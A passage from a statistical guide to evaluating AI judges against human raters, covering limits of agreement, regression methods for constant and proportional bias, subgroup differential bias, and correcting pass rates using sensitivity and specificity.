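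*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) used this kind of bootstrap on a sample of 50 items. One pair of human raters had a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, with an interval from 0.71 to 1.00. With only ten or so prompts, the bootstrap tends to give intervals that are too narrow.

Scoring the same answer repeatedly needs a different correction. Averaging several runs of a judge removes some of its random error, so the limits are too narrow for anyone who plans to use a single run. Bland and Altman add the missing variance back. For a judge run r times per answer, with a standard deviation of sᵣ between runs, their correction changes the standard deviation of the differences from s to √(s² + (1 − 1/r)sᵣ²).

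Jade and Yartsev (2025), in *ChatGPT for automated grading of short answer questions in mechanical ventilation*, averaged GPT-4o's marks over five sessions before comparing them with an expert's. The limits of agreement were −5.21 to +2.52 on a 10-point scale. Their estimate of the variance between sessions, 1.67, implies limits of roughly −5.8 to +3.1 for a single session.

### When AI scores don't suit the plot

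Many judges give only whole numbers, so points on the plot overlap. If the panel's scores are averages, the points also form diagonal stripes, one for each score the judge can give. The stripes slope steeply downwards, but this is an artifact of the whole-number scores. Jitter, a small random shift in each plotted position, makes hidden points visible. The calculations should still use the original scores.

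A score ceiling can make a judge's bias differ between subgroups even when the judge applies the same rule to everyone. On a 0-to-10 scale, an answer that people rate 9 can't be overrated by more than one point. Suppose a judge adds two points to every human score, up to the maximum of 10. If people rate most standard answers 9 and most second-language answers 6, the biases are about +1 and +2, a differential bias of one point. Comparing answers with similar panel scores exposes this effect, though noise in the reference scores limits the comparison. Reporting how many scores in each subgroup are at the maximum also exposes it.

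**Skewed differences.** A judge that is usually right but occasionally gives a terrible answer full marks produces differences with a long upper tail. Limits based on the standard deviation then fit badly at both ends. The analyst can use the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles instead, but with 50 answers, each percentile depends on the one or two most extreme differences. Gerke (2020), in *Reporting Standards for a Bland–Altman Agreement Analysis*, warns that simple percentiles aren't enough. For a small subgroup, the share of answers that the judge mis-scores by more than two points, with an interval, may be more useful. The analyst should draw a separate histogram for each subgroup, since skew in a small subgroup may not be visible in a pooled histogram.

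A single prompt can account for much of the differential bias. Suppose five of the second-language answers responded to the same prompt, and the judge overrated each by four points because of a mistake in the grading instructions for that prompt. The other 45 would have a bias of +0.44, so this prompt would account for half of the differential bias. Recalculating it with each prompt left out in turn reveals such cases. Bland and Altman kept a peak-flow reading that they suspected was faulty, and keeping suspect data is a good default. If there is a clear reason to exclude a prompt, the analyst can report the results with and without it.

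### Published analyses of AI graders

Few evaluations of AI graders use limits of agreement. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 studies and recorded a weighted kappa for 38, a correlation for 22, and other indices for the remaining five, none of them limits of agreement. The review recorded only one type of index per study and gave kappa priority, so some studies may also have reported limits. Medicine routinely plots limits of agreement to compare instruments, but *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) lists agreement rates, kappa and correlation as the widely reported measures for AI judges.

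Besides Jade and Yartsev, at least three studies give limits for overall scores:

- Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring in a Voice-Based Virtual Standardized Patient*, had DeepSeek-V3 and ten faculty members score 92 medical students' interviews with a simulated patient.
- Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, compared GPT-4's ratings of search results with human ones.
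- *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks* compared ChatGPT and two other models with human reviewers of abstracts.

The table gives all results as AI minus human, which reverses the signs in Gao and colleagues' paper.

| Study | Scale | Bias | Limits of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jade and Yartsev | 0 to 10 | −1.34 | −5.21 to +2.52 |
| Gao and colleagues | 0 to 100 | −1.26 | −7.48 to +4.95 |
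| Rahmani and colleagues | 0 to 3 | +0.28 | about −1.6 to +2.1 |
| *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks* (ChatGPT) | Composite score | +0.24 | −0.99 to +1.47 |

The figures in the Jade and Yartsev row come from their table, because the narrower limits in their text (−3.83 to 2.24) aren't centred on the reported bias. Rahmani and colleagues report limits of −2.1 to 1.62 and describe GPT-4 as the more generous rater, which makes sense only if they subtracted GPT-4's score from the human one.

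In the first three studies, the average error is much smaller than the error on individual items. Rahmani and colleagues' limits span 3.7 points on a scale where two scores can differ by at most 3 in either direction. Gao and colleagues' limits are narrow for a 100-point scale partly because both sets of scores were bunched near the top, with standard deviations of only 4.6 for the AI and 3.4 for the faculty.

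Gao and colleagues also found a slope of −0.55 points per point when they subtracted the AI's score from the human one. The negative slope means the AI was relatively harsh on weaker students, although they say it was relatively generous to them. The ranges are consistent with harshness, since the AI's lowest score was 77 and the faculty's was 84. On a plot against the average, a wider spread in the AI's scores always produces a slope in this direction, so part of the slope may only reflect random error in those scores.

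No published study of an AI grader seems to give separate limits of agreement for different kinds of input. Several come close:

- *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and expert evaluation in endodontic education* gives bias and limits for five marking criteria. The bias ranged from +0.21 for one criterion to +1.58 for another.
- Mohtadi and Demartini drew separate plots for two kinds of cluster in their search data. The plotted values were agreement coefficients for each query, though, so the plots don't show whether the judge scored too high or too low.
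- *Calibration of AI large language models with human subject matter experts* sorted grading errors on 2,358 dental answers by question level and response style, but by the size of the error and not its direction.
- *M-GATE* reports signed bias by language group, on a five-point scale. The judges scored 0.29 points below people in high-resource languages and 0.35 below in the middle group, with no bias in low-resource languages.

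*M-GATE* shows why it helps to break down signed differences by subgroup. The correlations did not reveal a problem in low-resource languages, yet judge scores minus human scores were about a third of a point higher for answers in those languages than for the others. The gap could come from the judges or from human raters being stricter in some languages than in others.

*Clinical Failure of General-Purpose AI in Photographic Scoliosis Assessment* applies the full analysis to language models, though the models were measuring the curvature of patients' spines from photographs rather than grading. Claude overestimated curves in the upper back by 5.0° and underestimated those in the lower back by 6.2°. Pooling the two regions would have cancelled out most of the bias.

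### What to report

Gerke compared seven published checklists for Bland–Altman analyses and judged the most comprehensive to be that of Abu-Arafeh, Jordan and Drummond (2016), in *Reporting of method comparison studies*. Their 13 items can be adapted to AI scorers as follows:

| Checklist items | What to report for an AI scorer |
|---|---|
| 1. Acceptable limits, set in advance | The acceptance margins for bias and differential bias |
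| 2. Structure of the data | Numbers of prompts, answers, raters and judge runs |
| 3. Repeatability | How much the judge's and the raters' scores change on a second attempt |
| 4–5. A plot, checks for normality, trend and constant spread, and any transformation | The same, for each subgroup |
| 6–9. Bias and limits, drawn and stated, with their precision | The same, for each subgroup |
| 10. Whether the range of measurements is wide enough | The spread of quality in each subgroup |
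| 11. Whether the intervals allow for repeated data | Whether the bootstrap drew prompts or single answers |
| 12–13. Software and distributional assumptions | Also the judge's exact version and prompt |

Even careful analysts miss items on the list. Gerke applied it to a study of heart scans and found that nobody had set acceptable limits beforehand, so acceptability had to be judged after the results were known.

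For item 10, Gerke used a test that works equally well on judge scores. The analyst shuffles the pairs, so that each judge score is paired with the human score of a different answer, and recalculates the standard deviation of the differences. Narrow limits of agreement mean little if the shuffled scores agree nearly as well as the true pairs. In the heart data, the standard deviation was 1.21 for the true pairs and at least 7.12 in 1,000 shuffles. In Gao and colleagues' data, shuffling would raise it from about 3.2 to only 5.7.

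None of the 16 items across the seven checklists covers reporting results by subgroup. A report on an AI scorer should therefore add the differential bias with its interval, the number of prompts used for each subgroup's estimate, and whether the analyst chose the subgroups before seeing the scores.

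## Separating constant from proportional bias with regression

If a difference plot slopes, the judge's bias depends on how good the answer is. Regression measures this by fitting a line to each subgroup:

judge's score = a + b × reference score

Baumdicker and Hölker (2019), in *Method comparison with repeated measurements*, read an intercept (a) other than 0 as a constant difference between two methods and a slope (b) other than 1 as a proportional one. The bias at a reference score of x is a + (b − 1)x. In this invented example, the lines differ between two languages:

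| Subgroup | Intercept | Slope | Bias at 3 | Bias at 6 | Bias at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | +0.5 | 1.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Swahili | +2.9 | 0.6 | +1.7 | +0.5 | −0.7 |

If the answers in both languages average 6, the differential bias is zero. But the judge still scores a weak Swahili answer 1.2 points higher than an equally weak English one, and a strong Swahili answer 1.2 points lower than an equally strong English one.

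The Swahili intercept of 2.9 is the predicted score for an answer that people rate 0, and there may be no such answers in the data. Subtracting a typical score, such as 6, from every reference score makes the intercept easier to interpret. One regression can then test both differences:

judge's score = a + b(x − 6) + cG + dG(x − 6)

Here G is 1 for Swahili and 0 for English, so c is the differential bias at a reference score of 6, and d is the difference in slopes. In the example, c is 0 and d is −0.4. Bootstrapping by prompt gives an interval for each coefficient.

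*Analytical Agreement and Diagnostic Performance of a Commercial Point-of-Care Lipid Testing System* concludes that most of the device's measurements had both kinds of bias, but that triglycerides had only constant bias because the 95% interval for their slope included 1. With a small sample, the interval can include 1 even when there is proportional bias, so its width matters too.

A regression slope can reveal a problem that rank correlation misses. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a person and an AI judge rated 20 pairs of program code, each with a raw version and one tidied up by a language model. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.77, but the gap between the two versions was 2.8 times as large in the judge's ratings as in the person's. The judge may exaggerate all differences in quality, or it may be especially harsh on raw code. Regression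 can't separate these explanations because nearly all the weak examples are in one subgroup.

### How a noisy reference flattens the slope

Ordinary least squares, the usual way to fit a line, assumes that the reference scores contain no error. If they do, the fitted slope is too close to zero, an effect known as regression dilution. *Reflection on modern methods* gives the formula:

observed slope = reliability × true slope

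Suppose a perfect scorer rates every answer at its true quality, and the panel's reliability is 0.7. The fitted slope is 0.7, although the true slope is 1. If the average score is 6, the intercept is 1.8. The scorer appears to overrate weak answers and underrate strong ones because the answers with the highest panel scores include many that the panel overrated by chance, and the scorer rates these lower.

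In a difference plot, the same noise gives this scorer a false slope of −0.3 against the panel's score and about −0.2 against the average of the two scores.

Noise in the panel's scores can also create a false gap between subgroups. Suppose the English answers really are better, averaging 7 against 5 for Swahili, and the panel's reliability is 0.7 within each language. An analyst fits one slope for both languages and adds a term for language. The slope of 0.7 accounts for only 1.4 of the 2 points between the languages, so the other 0.6 appears as a false preference for English. The simple mean difference is correctly zero in both languages.

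Gayed's comparison of essays within human score bands has the same weakness. Since the German speakers' essays had higher human scores overall, even an unbiased model would tend to score them higher than the Japanese speakers' within a band.

Slopes can also differ between languages when the scorer has no bias. If the panel's error variance is 1 in both languages, but the variance in true quality is 4 in English and 1.5 in Swahili, the panel's reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.6. A perfect scorer would then have a slope of 0.8 in English and 0.6 in Swahili.

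### Do judges really squeeze scores towards the middle?

Several studies have found that AI judges avoid extreme scores, according to *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026). Regression dilution can produce the same pattern, so a study needs to rule it out.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, did this with 977 Portuguese practice essays for a Brazilian exam, which twelve judges scored from 0 to 1,000. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. But each essay had only one human score, so noise in that score could account for part of this pattern.

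Sunkavalli therefore turned to four sets of English essays, each scored by two independent raters. Grouping the essays by the first rater's score and comparing the judges with the second rater removes the problem, because the second rater's errors are unrelated to the grouping. On two sets, all 11 remaining judges still squeezed their scores into a narrower range. Another set showed no such effect, and the last showed the reverse, so developers need to check for it on their own task.

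Two independent ratings per answer also let us correct the slope. The correlation between the raters estimates the reliability of a single rating, and dividing the observed slope by the reliability of the scores used in the regression estimates the true slope. For the perfect scorer, this gives 0.7 / 0.7 = 1. *Regression dilution bias* (Berglund, 2012) explains how to collect repeat measurements for this correction and describes situations where it isn't appropriate.

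### Deming regression

Deming regression allows for error in both sets of scores. Each answer has an unknown true quality, μ, and:

- Panel's score = μ + panel error
- Judge's score = a + bμ + judge error

The analyst has to supply λ, the panel's error variance divided by the judge's. If s²ₓ is the variance of the panel's scores, s²ᵧ the variance of the judge's and sₓᵧ their covariance, the slope is:

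b = [λs²ᵧ − s²ₓ + √((λs²ᵧ − s²ₓ)² + 4λs²ₓᵧ)] / (2λsₓᵧ)

The intercept is the judge's mean minus b times the panel's mean.

For example, let the panel's scores have a variance of 4.0, the judge's a variance of 3.4, and the covariance be 2.8. With a reliability of 0.7, the panel's error variance is 1.2. If the judge's is 0.6, λ is 2, and the slope is (2.8 + 8.4) / 11.2 = 1. The answer depends on getting λ right:

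| Assumed λ | Fitted slope |
|---|---|
| 0 (no panel error, as in ordinary least squares) | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.09 |

The choice of λ matters less with laboratory data. *Precision Profile Weighted Deming Regression for Methods Comparison* (Hawkins and Kraker, 2025) compares two vitamin D tests, one with 12 to 31 times the error variance of the other. Assuming equal error variances gave a slope of 1.086, and assuming a ratio of 25 gave 1.096. λ matters more when the correlation is weaker, and these two tests had a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.76 in the example above.

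The judge's error variance is hard to estimate because running the judge several times on the same answer measures only how much its scores vary between runs. In Sunkavalli's Portuguese data, the variance between repeated runs was 1,877, while the variance from judges' consistent disagreements over particular essays was 3,471. Repeated runs would capture only about a third of a judge's error variance there. Using them to estimate all of it would raise λ in the example from 2 to 5.7 and the slope from 1.00 to 1.12.

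Hawkins and Kraker had a similar problem. The scatter around their vitamin D line was 2.5 times what earlier precision studies of the two tests had implied. They recommend checking for excess scatter after every fit.

For an AI judge, it may be easier to divide the ordinary slope by the panel's reliability, because this doesn't require the judge's error variance. Both methods assume that the panel's errors are unrelated to the judge's, so neither can detect an error that the panel and the judge share.

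Swapping the two axes doesn't avoid dilution, because the judge's noise then flattens the line. In the example, the slope for predicting the panel's score from the judge's is 0.82. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, fits the line in this direction, which suits the paper's aim of correcting scores. But Morandi interprets a slope well below 1 as a sign that the judge squeezes scores towards the middle. It suggests instead that the judge exaggerates differences or that its scores are noisy, because correcting squeezed scores would take a slope above 1.

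### Errors that grow with the score, and several instruments at once

Ordinary Deming regression assumes that the error variance is constant. In laboratory tests it usually grows with the quantity measured, μ, so Hawkins and Kraker give less weight to readings with larger errors. They model the error variance as σ² + (κμ)², which is roughly constant when μ is small and roughly proportional to μ² when μ is large. In their simulations, the intercepts and slopes were almost as accurate when σ and κ were estimated from the data as when they were known in advance.

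This formula may not suit an AI judge. Scores near either end of a fixed scale have less room to vary, so the error may be largest in the middle. A plot of the scatter around the line would show whether the formula fits.

Hawkins and Kraker (2026), in *Multiple Instrument Methods Comparison by Precision-weighted Deming Regression*, extend the method to several instruments, each with its own intercept, slope and error variance. In one example, they analysed 83 samples measured under eight combinations of preparation method, instrument and reagent batch. Changing either the preparation method or the instrument lowered the slope by about 0.03.

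The paper compares each instrument with the consensus of all the instruments. For AI judges, this would hide any bias they share. The model can also use one instrument as the fixed reference, and for AI judges this should be the human panel.

### Passing–Bablok regression

Passing–Bablok regression is less sensitive to outliers and doesn't assume that errors are normally distributed. It works as follows:

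1. Draw a line between every pair of points and calculate its slope.
2. Discard pairs of identical points and slopes of exactly −1.
3. Sort the remaining slopes and count those below −1. Call this number K.
4. The estimate of b is the slope K places above the median.
5. The estimate of a is the median of (judge's score − b × panel's score).

The shift by K ensures that swapping the two methods gives an equivalent line. If the panel scores four answers 2, 4, 6 and 8 and the judge scores them 3, 4, 7 and 8, the six pairwise slopes are 0.5, 0.5, 0.83, 1, 1 and 1.5. None is below −1, so K is 0 and b is the ordinary median, about 0.92. The intercept a is also about 0.92.

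*Reliability Associated with the Measurement of Continuous Variables in Veterinary Medicine* recommends Passing–Bablok regression when the assumptions of Deming regression don't hold. But Passing–Bablok also requires a linear relationship, and the judge's error variance must equal b² times the panel's, where b is the true slope. If b is 1, the judge and the panel must be equally noisy. In the Deming example, where the panel has twice the judge's error variance, Passing–Bablok would give a slope of about 0.91 in a large, normally distributed sample.

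It also assumes continuous scores, which many AI judges don't give. Suppose the panel rates five answers 2 and five others 4. The judge gives the first five 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the others 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4. Its average rises from 2.4 to 3.6 as the panel's rating rises from 2 to 4, a slope of 0.6.

The line between two answers with the same panel score is vertical. Bablok and Passing, in *Application of statistical procedures in analytical instrument testing*, give these lines a slope of plus or minus infinity, and their procedure estimates a slope of 1 for the ten answers. Leaving the vertical lines out gives 0.5. The remaining lines can only have slopes of 0, 0.5 or 1, so the estimate jumps between these values. This makes the method a poor choice for a judge on a five-point scale, but it may suit a reward model whose scores are continuous and include a few extreme values.

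Baumdicker and Hölker adapted the method for repeated measurements. Their version leaves out lines between repeated readings of the same sample, because these lines reflect only random error. Keeping them can make the shift by K pull the slope estimate towards 1, so that the two measurement methods look more alike than they are. The correction matters most when there are few samples or when one sample supplies most of the readings.

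Repeated runs of a judge on one answer fit this description, but different answers to one prompt don't. Those answers differ in quality, so the lines between them contain useful information. Bootstrapping by prompt accounts for the dependence between answers to the same prompt.

### When a simple mean is enough

With a few large subgroups, the mean difference in each is usually the best place to start, because random error in the panel's scores averages out. The mean is enough if the analyst only wants to know the average error on the answers that users receive.

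A regression model is useful when the analyst also needs to know why the means differ. Suppose a judge's score is 2 + 0.7 × true quality in every language. If the true quality of English answers averages 7 and that of Swahili answers averages 5, the mean biases are −0.1 and +0.5. The differential bias of 0.6 points is real, but it comes from the difference in quality, since the judge gives equally good answers the same score in both languages. A regression that allows for noise in the panel's scores can show this.

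Regression models also help when many scores are at the top of the scale, when there are many small subgroups, and when subgroups overlap. For example, Swahili prompts may also be harder and get shorter answers.

### The Skewed Score framework

*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a family of models for scores from both people and AI judges. The models are Bayesian, so they combine the data with initial assumptions about each effect to give a range of plausible values for it.

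The models assume that each whole-number score comes from a continuous hidden scale, divided by cutpoints. For a score from 1 to 10, the probability of a score of j or less is:

logit P(score ≤ j) = cⱼ − φ

The logit of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), cⱼ is a cutpoint and φ is the answer's position on the hidden scale. One version of the model calculates φ from who graded the answer, which language model wrote it and which question it answers:

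φ = β₀ + β₁(grader) + β₂(language model) + β₃(question) + β₄(grader, question)

The β₁ term measures how generous each grader is overall. The β₄ term allows a grader to be more generous on some questions than on others. Replacing questions with subgroups would make β₄ a measure of differential bias.

All the examples in the paper use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but provide no evidence about real judges. In one example, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between graders, was below zero. It rose substantially once Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's overall tendency to score high or low, so most of the disagreement came from constant offsets.

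The hidden scale helps with score ceilings because it lets the analyst attribute a generous judge's smaller bias on good answers to the ceiling rather than to the subgroup. But the scale has no natural unit, so the analyst has to simulate scores from the model to express an effect in points.

This equation has no slope for the judge, and people and judges share cutpoints, so it describes constant bias well but not a judge that compresses its scores into a narrower range. If one subgroup has weaker answers, that compression could be mistaken for differential bias.

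Many-facet Rasch models, which come from educational testing, have the same limitation. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits one to human raters and another to AI raters:

log [P(score = c + 1) / P(score = c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ꜀

Here θ is the answer's quality, ρ the rater's severity, δ the difficulty of scoring well on that criterion and τ꜀ the threshold between neighbouring scores.

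Sunkavalli also used a model of this kind. The 12 judges ranged from 30 points too generous (Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 points too harsh (Claude Sonnet 4.6) relative to the human scores for the Portuguese essays. Their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Differences in overall severity made up 16.7% of the variance in the judges' scores, while differences in severity between essay prompts made up only 1.0%. But the second figure measures only differences among the judges, so it can't reveal a bias they all share on one prompt.

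### Bridge: a slope and several possible causes

Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, include both a slope and measured properties of the answer. Their model, Bridge, places human and AI ratings on separate hidden scales, each with its own cutpoints, and connects them:

Z(judge) = βZ(human) + γ₁X₁ + γ₂X₂ + …

The Xs are properties such as length or the amount of bold text. A positive γ means the judge favours the property more than people do, and a negative γ means the judge favours it less. If an X were 1 for Swahili and 0 for English, its γ would be a differential bias.

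Nobody can observe the human hidden score directly, so Polo and colleagues fit the model in three steps:

1. Find the probability that the judge gives each possible score, either from the judge model's own output probabilities or by sampling its verdict 50 times.
2. Convert those probabilities into a position on the judge's hidden scale.
3. Use that position and the Xs to predict the human ratings, by ordered logistic regression.

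They tested six judges, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 8B, on two benchmarks. BigGen Bench supplied 2,780 answers rated from 1 to 5, and Chatbot Arena supplied 5,000 contests between two chatbots. The researchers began with 47 properties, combined those that were closely related and corrected for the number of tests. These are the ranges of γ across the six judges:

| Property | BigGen Bench | Chatbot Arena |
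|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.83 to −0.39 | −2.05 to −0.54 |
| Creativity and engagement | Not significant | −1.27 to −0.32 |
| Bold text | Not significant | +0.25 to +0.77 |

The result for length is surprising because researchers often report that AI judges rate long answers too highly. Polo and colleagues think their result differs from earlier work because they analysed individual answers rather than whole systems. They also stress that their coefficients are associations and may not be causal.

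Regression dilution could be another explanation. Bridge assumes that the judge's hidden score contains no random error beyond the effects of the listed properties. If the score does contain random error, and people tend to prefer longer answers, length will help to predict the human rating even for a judge that treats length exactly as people do. The estimated γ would then be negative.

A simple linear version shows how large this effect could be. Suppose human preference has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.3 with length. The false γ would be about −0.16 if the judge's random error had a variance of 0.5, and about −0.66 if the variance were 2. These figures are only a guide, because *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* notes that the usual formula for dilution is approximate in logistic regression.

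Of the six judges, GPT-4.1 had the length coefficient closest to zero on both benchmarks, and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano had the one furthest from zero. Dilution would produce this pattern if the smaller model were noisier, but there could also be a real difference in how the two models treat length. The paper's simulations cover curved relationships but not this kind of random error in the judge. A swap test on length, with human votes, would be stronger evidence.

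Polo and colleagues also split the Chatbot Arena questions into technical and non-technical ones. They found no significant differences between judges and people on the technical questions, but the split left them with less data, so the judges' biases may not be smaller there.

### Partial pooling for small subgroups

With 30 languages and 20 answers in each, some languages will have a large measured bias by chance. Partial pooling reduces this problem by moving each subgroup's estimate towards the overall mean, with smaller subgroups moving further. In the simplest case:

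pooled estimate = w × subgroup bias + (1 − w) × overall bias

w = τ² / (τ² + s²/n)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true biases across subgroups, s is the standard deviation of individual differences and n is the number of answers in the subgroup. The model estimates τ from the data.

Suppose τ is 0.3 points, s is 1.5 and the overall bias is +0.2. For a language with a measured bias of +1.2, the result depends on the number of answers:

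| Answers in the language | Weight on its own data | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 | +0.49 |
| 20 | 0.44 | +0.64 |
| 50 | 0.67 | +0.87 |
| 200 | 0.89 | +1.09 |

For most languages, this makes the estimate more accurate. With 20 answers, the typical error falls from about 0.34 to 0.22 points. In the earlier example of 50 clusters with no real differences between them, τ would usually be close to zero, and the worst cluster's estimate would move most of the way back to the average.

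But if the judge overrates one language by one point more than the average, the pooled gap from 20 answers would average only 0.44 points. Pooling therefore works worst for small subgroups with an unusually large bias, which are often what the analyst is looking for.

Dubois and colleagues use partial pooling for graders, with separate averages for people and AI judges. Morandi describes it for grading rubrics, where estimates for a new rubric with only five human-scored answers can use data from the other rubrics. The paper's experiments, however, use a single rubric. Pooling only among similar subgroups, such as related languages, should shrink real gaps less if the biases in those subgroups are also similar.

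Partial pooling helps the analyst decide which of many subgroups to investigate first. The analyst should use a subgroup's unpooled estimate and interval to decide whether its bias is acceptable, and collect more answers if the interval is too wide.

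## Testing pass/fail verdicts and pairwise preferences

Many AI judges give no score. They pass or fail an answer, or pick the better of two. A difference plot is of little use for verdicts, because judge minus panel can only be +1 (the judge passes a bad answer), −1 (it fails a good one) or 0. The analyst counts the two kinds of error separately instead, using two rates for each subgroup:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of good answers that the judge passes.
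- **Specificity** is the share of bad answers that the judge fails.

"Good" here means that the human panel passed the answer.

### Two equally good subgroups, ten points apart

Suppose half the answers in each of two languages are good, and the judge is worse at catching bad answers in Swahili:

| Subgroup | Sensitivity | Specificity | Good answers passed | Bad answers passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
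| English | 0.9 | 0.7 | 45% of all answers | 15% | 60% |
| Swahili | 0.9 | 0.5 | 45% of all answers | 25% | 70% |

Anyone comparing the pass rates would conclude that the model answers better in Swahili.

The judge's bias is +10 points in English and +20 in Swahili, but these figures hold only while half the answers are good. If θ is the true share of good answers, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity, then:

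pass rate = (1 − q₀) + (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ

This is a straight line with an intercept and a slope, so a judge that gives verdicts usually has both constant and proportional bias. In English, the bias is +10 percentage points when 50% of answers are good, zero at 75% and −6 points at 90%.

The slope, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is called Youden's J. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, show that the difference a judge measures between two AI systems is the true difference multiplied by J. That is why Schultzberg's judge, with a J of 0.85, measured a 2.0-point improvement as 1.7. In the table above, J is 0.6 in English and 0.4 in Swahili. A new model version that raised the share of good answers by 10 points in both languages would seem to gain 6 points in English and only 4 in Swahili.

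Collot and colleagues recommend choosing judges by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which ranks judges in the same order as J. In one of their cases, 8.3% of 1,000 items broke a safety rule. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless items, while the second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge had higher ordinary accuracy (90% against 85%) because most items were harmless, but the first had higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75).

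Balanced accuracy isn't enough for comparing subgroups, because it doesn't show whether the judge tends to pass bad answers or fail good ones. A judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.5 on one subgroup, and the reverse on another, has a balanced accuracy of 0.7 on both. If half the answers in each subgroup are good, the judge passes 70% of answers in the first and 30% in the second.

### Correcting the pass rate

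Solving the equation for θ gives a correction that epidemiologists have used for imperfect screening tests since 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges:

corrected share = (pass rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

This is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 50% for English and (0.7 + 0.5 − 1) / 0.4 = 50% for Swahili.

An analyst who pooled the two languages would find a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6, and would get different results:

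| | Pass rate | Corrected with pooled rates | Corrected with the subgroup's own rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Swahili | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| Both | 65% | 50% | 50% |

The pooled correction gets the overall share exactly right but doubles the false gap between the languages, from 10 points to 20. It assumes that the judge makes the same errors in both languages, so it treats the whole difference in pass rates as a difference in quality and divides it by J. In a poster on the same work, Lee and colleagues suggest correcting each group separately and then averaging when the judge's errors depend on something like answer length. An analyst comparing subgroups would skip the averaging.

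Correcting each language separately takes a lot of human labels. Suppose people label 100 random answers in each language, and the judge then gives verdicts on thousands more. The 95% margin of error on the corrected share of good answers would be about ±13 points in English and ±20 in Swahili, which is wider because the formula divides by a smaller J. Estimating the share from the 100 human labels alone would give ±10 points in either language.

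Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches using human votes from Chatbot Arena. For a fixed number of human labels, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat the human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. According to their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both.

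Subtracting each subgroup's measured bias from its pass rate is more precise, with margins of about ±9 points in English and ±10 in Swahili in the example. But this correction is wrong if the share of good answers changes. If 80% of the English answers in a new batch were good, the judge would pass 78% of the batch. Subtracting the old bias of 10 points would give 68%, while the formula gives the correct 80%. The formula assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but they may change if the new model's mistakes are harder to spot.

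If a judge chooses among several grades, a table of human grades against judge grades replaces the two rates. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that avoided the extremes of a six-grade scale. With 200 labelled items, the correction brought the estimated counts for four grades much closer to the truth but left the other two about as inaccurate as before.

### Fourteen judges that rarely said no

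Low specificity is a real problem. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), Jain, Ahmed and colleagues had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts had checked the feedback from six of the models.

Most of the judges correctly identified over 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but only 83.8% of the valid feedback.

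Overall accuracy did not reveal the problem because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that passed everything would have been right about 92.5% of the time. With a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25%, J is 0.21, so a true 10-point difference between two models' rates of valid feedback would appear as about 2 points.

Using more judges helped only a little. More than a quarter of the invalid feedback got past all 14 judges. A majority vote caught 19.2% of it, and a rule that rejected feedback if at least four judges marked it invalid caught 30.9%.

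Jain and colleagues therefore estimated the judges' error rates and the quality of the feedback together. If gᵢ is the share of model i's feedback that is valid, judge j's pass rate for that model should be:

Pᵢⱼ = gᵢ × sensitivityⱼ + (1 − gᵢ) × (1 − specificityⱼ)

The researchers used the 196 pass rates from 14 judges scoring 14 models to estimate 42 unknowns: 14 quality shares, 14 sensitivities and 14 specificities. Many combinations fit the pass rates about equally well, so the researchers added a penalty for departing from the values that human experts had established.

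Without any human data, the largest error in a model's estimated quality was 15.8 percentage points. With human labels for one model, the method did about as well as the best voting rule, whose largest error was 2.8 points. With labels for five models, the method's largest error fell to 1.2 points.

That last figure is less impressive than it looks, because five of the six labelled models were used for fitting and only one was left for testing. The "maximum" is therefore a single error, averaged over the six ways of choosing the test model. The models were also similar, with five of the six producing between 92.8% and 95.4% valid feedback. Guessing that each model would match the average of the other five would have missed by 2.3 points on average.

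The method also assumes that each judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for every model's feedback. An analyst who wants to find out whether a judge's errors differ between languages therefore can't simply replace the models with languages, because the method would treat any difference in pass rates as a difference in quality.

The newest judges in the study are from the Gemini 2.5 generation, and current judges may catch more mistakes. To test whether they do, a developer needs enough bad answers in each subgroup.

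### Why kappas are hard to compare

Researchers often report Cohen's kappa instead of sensitivity and specificity. It measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

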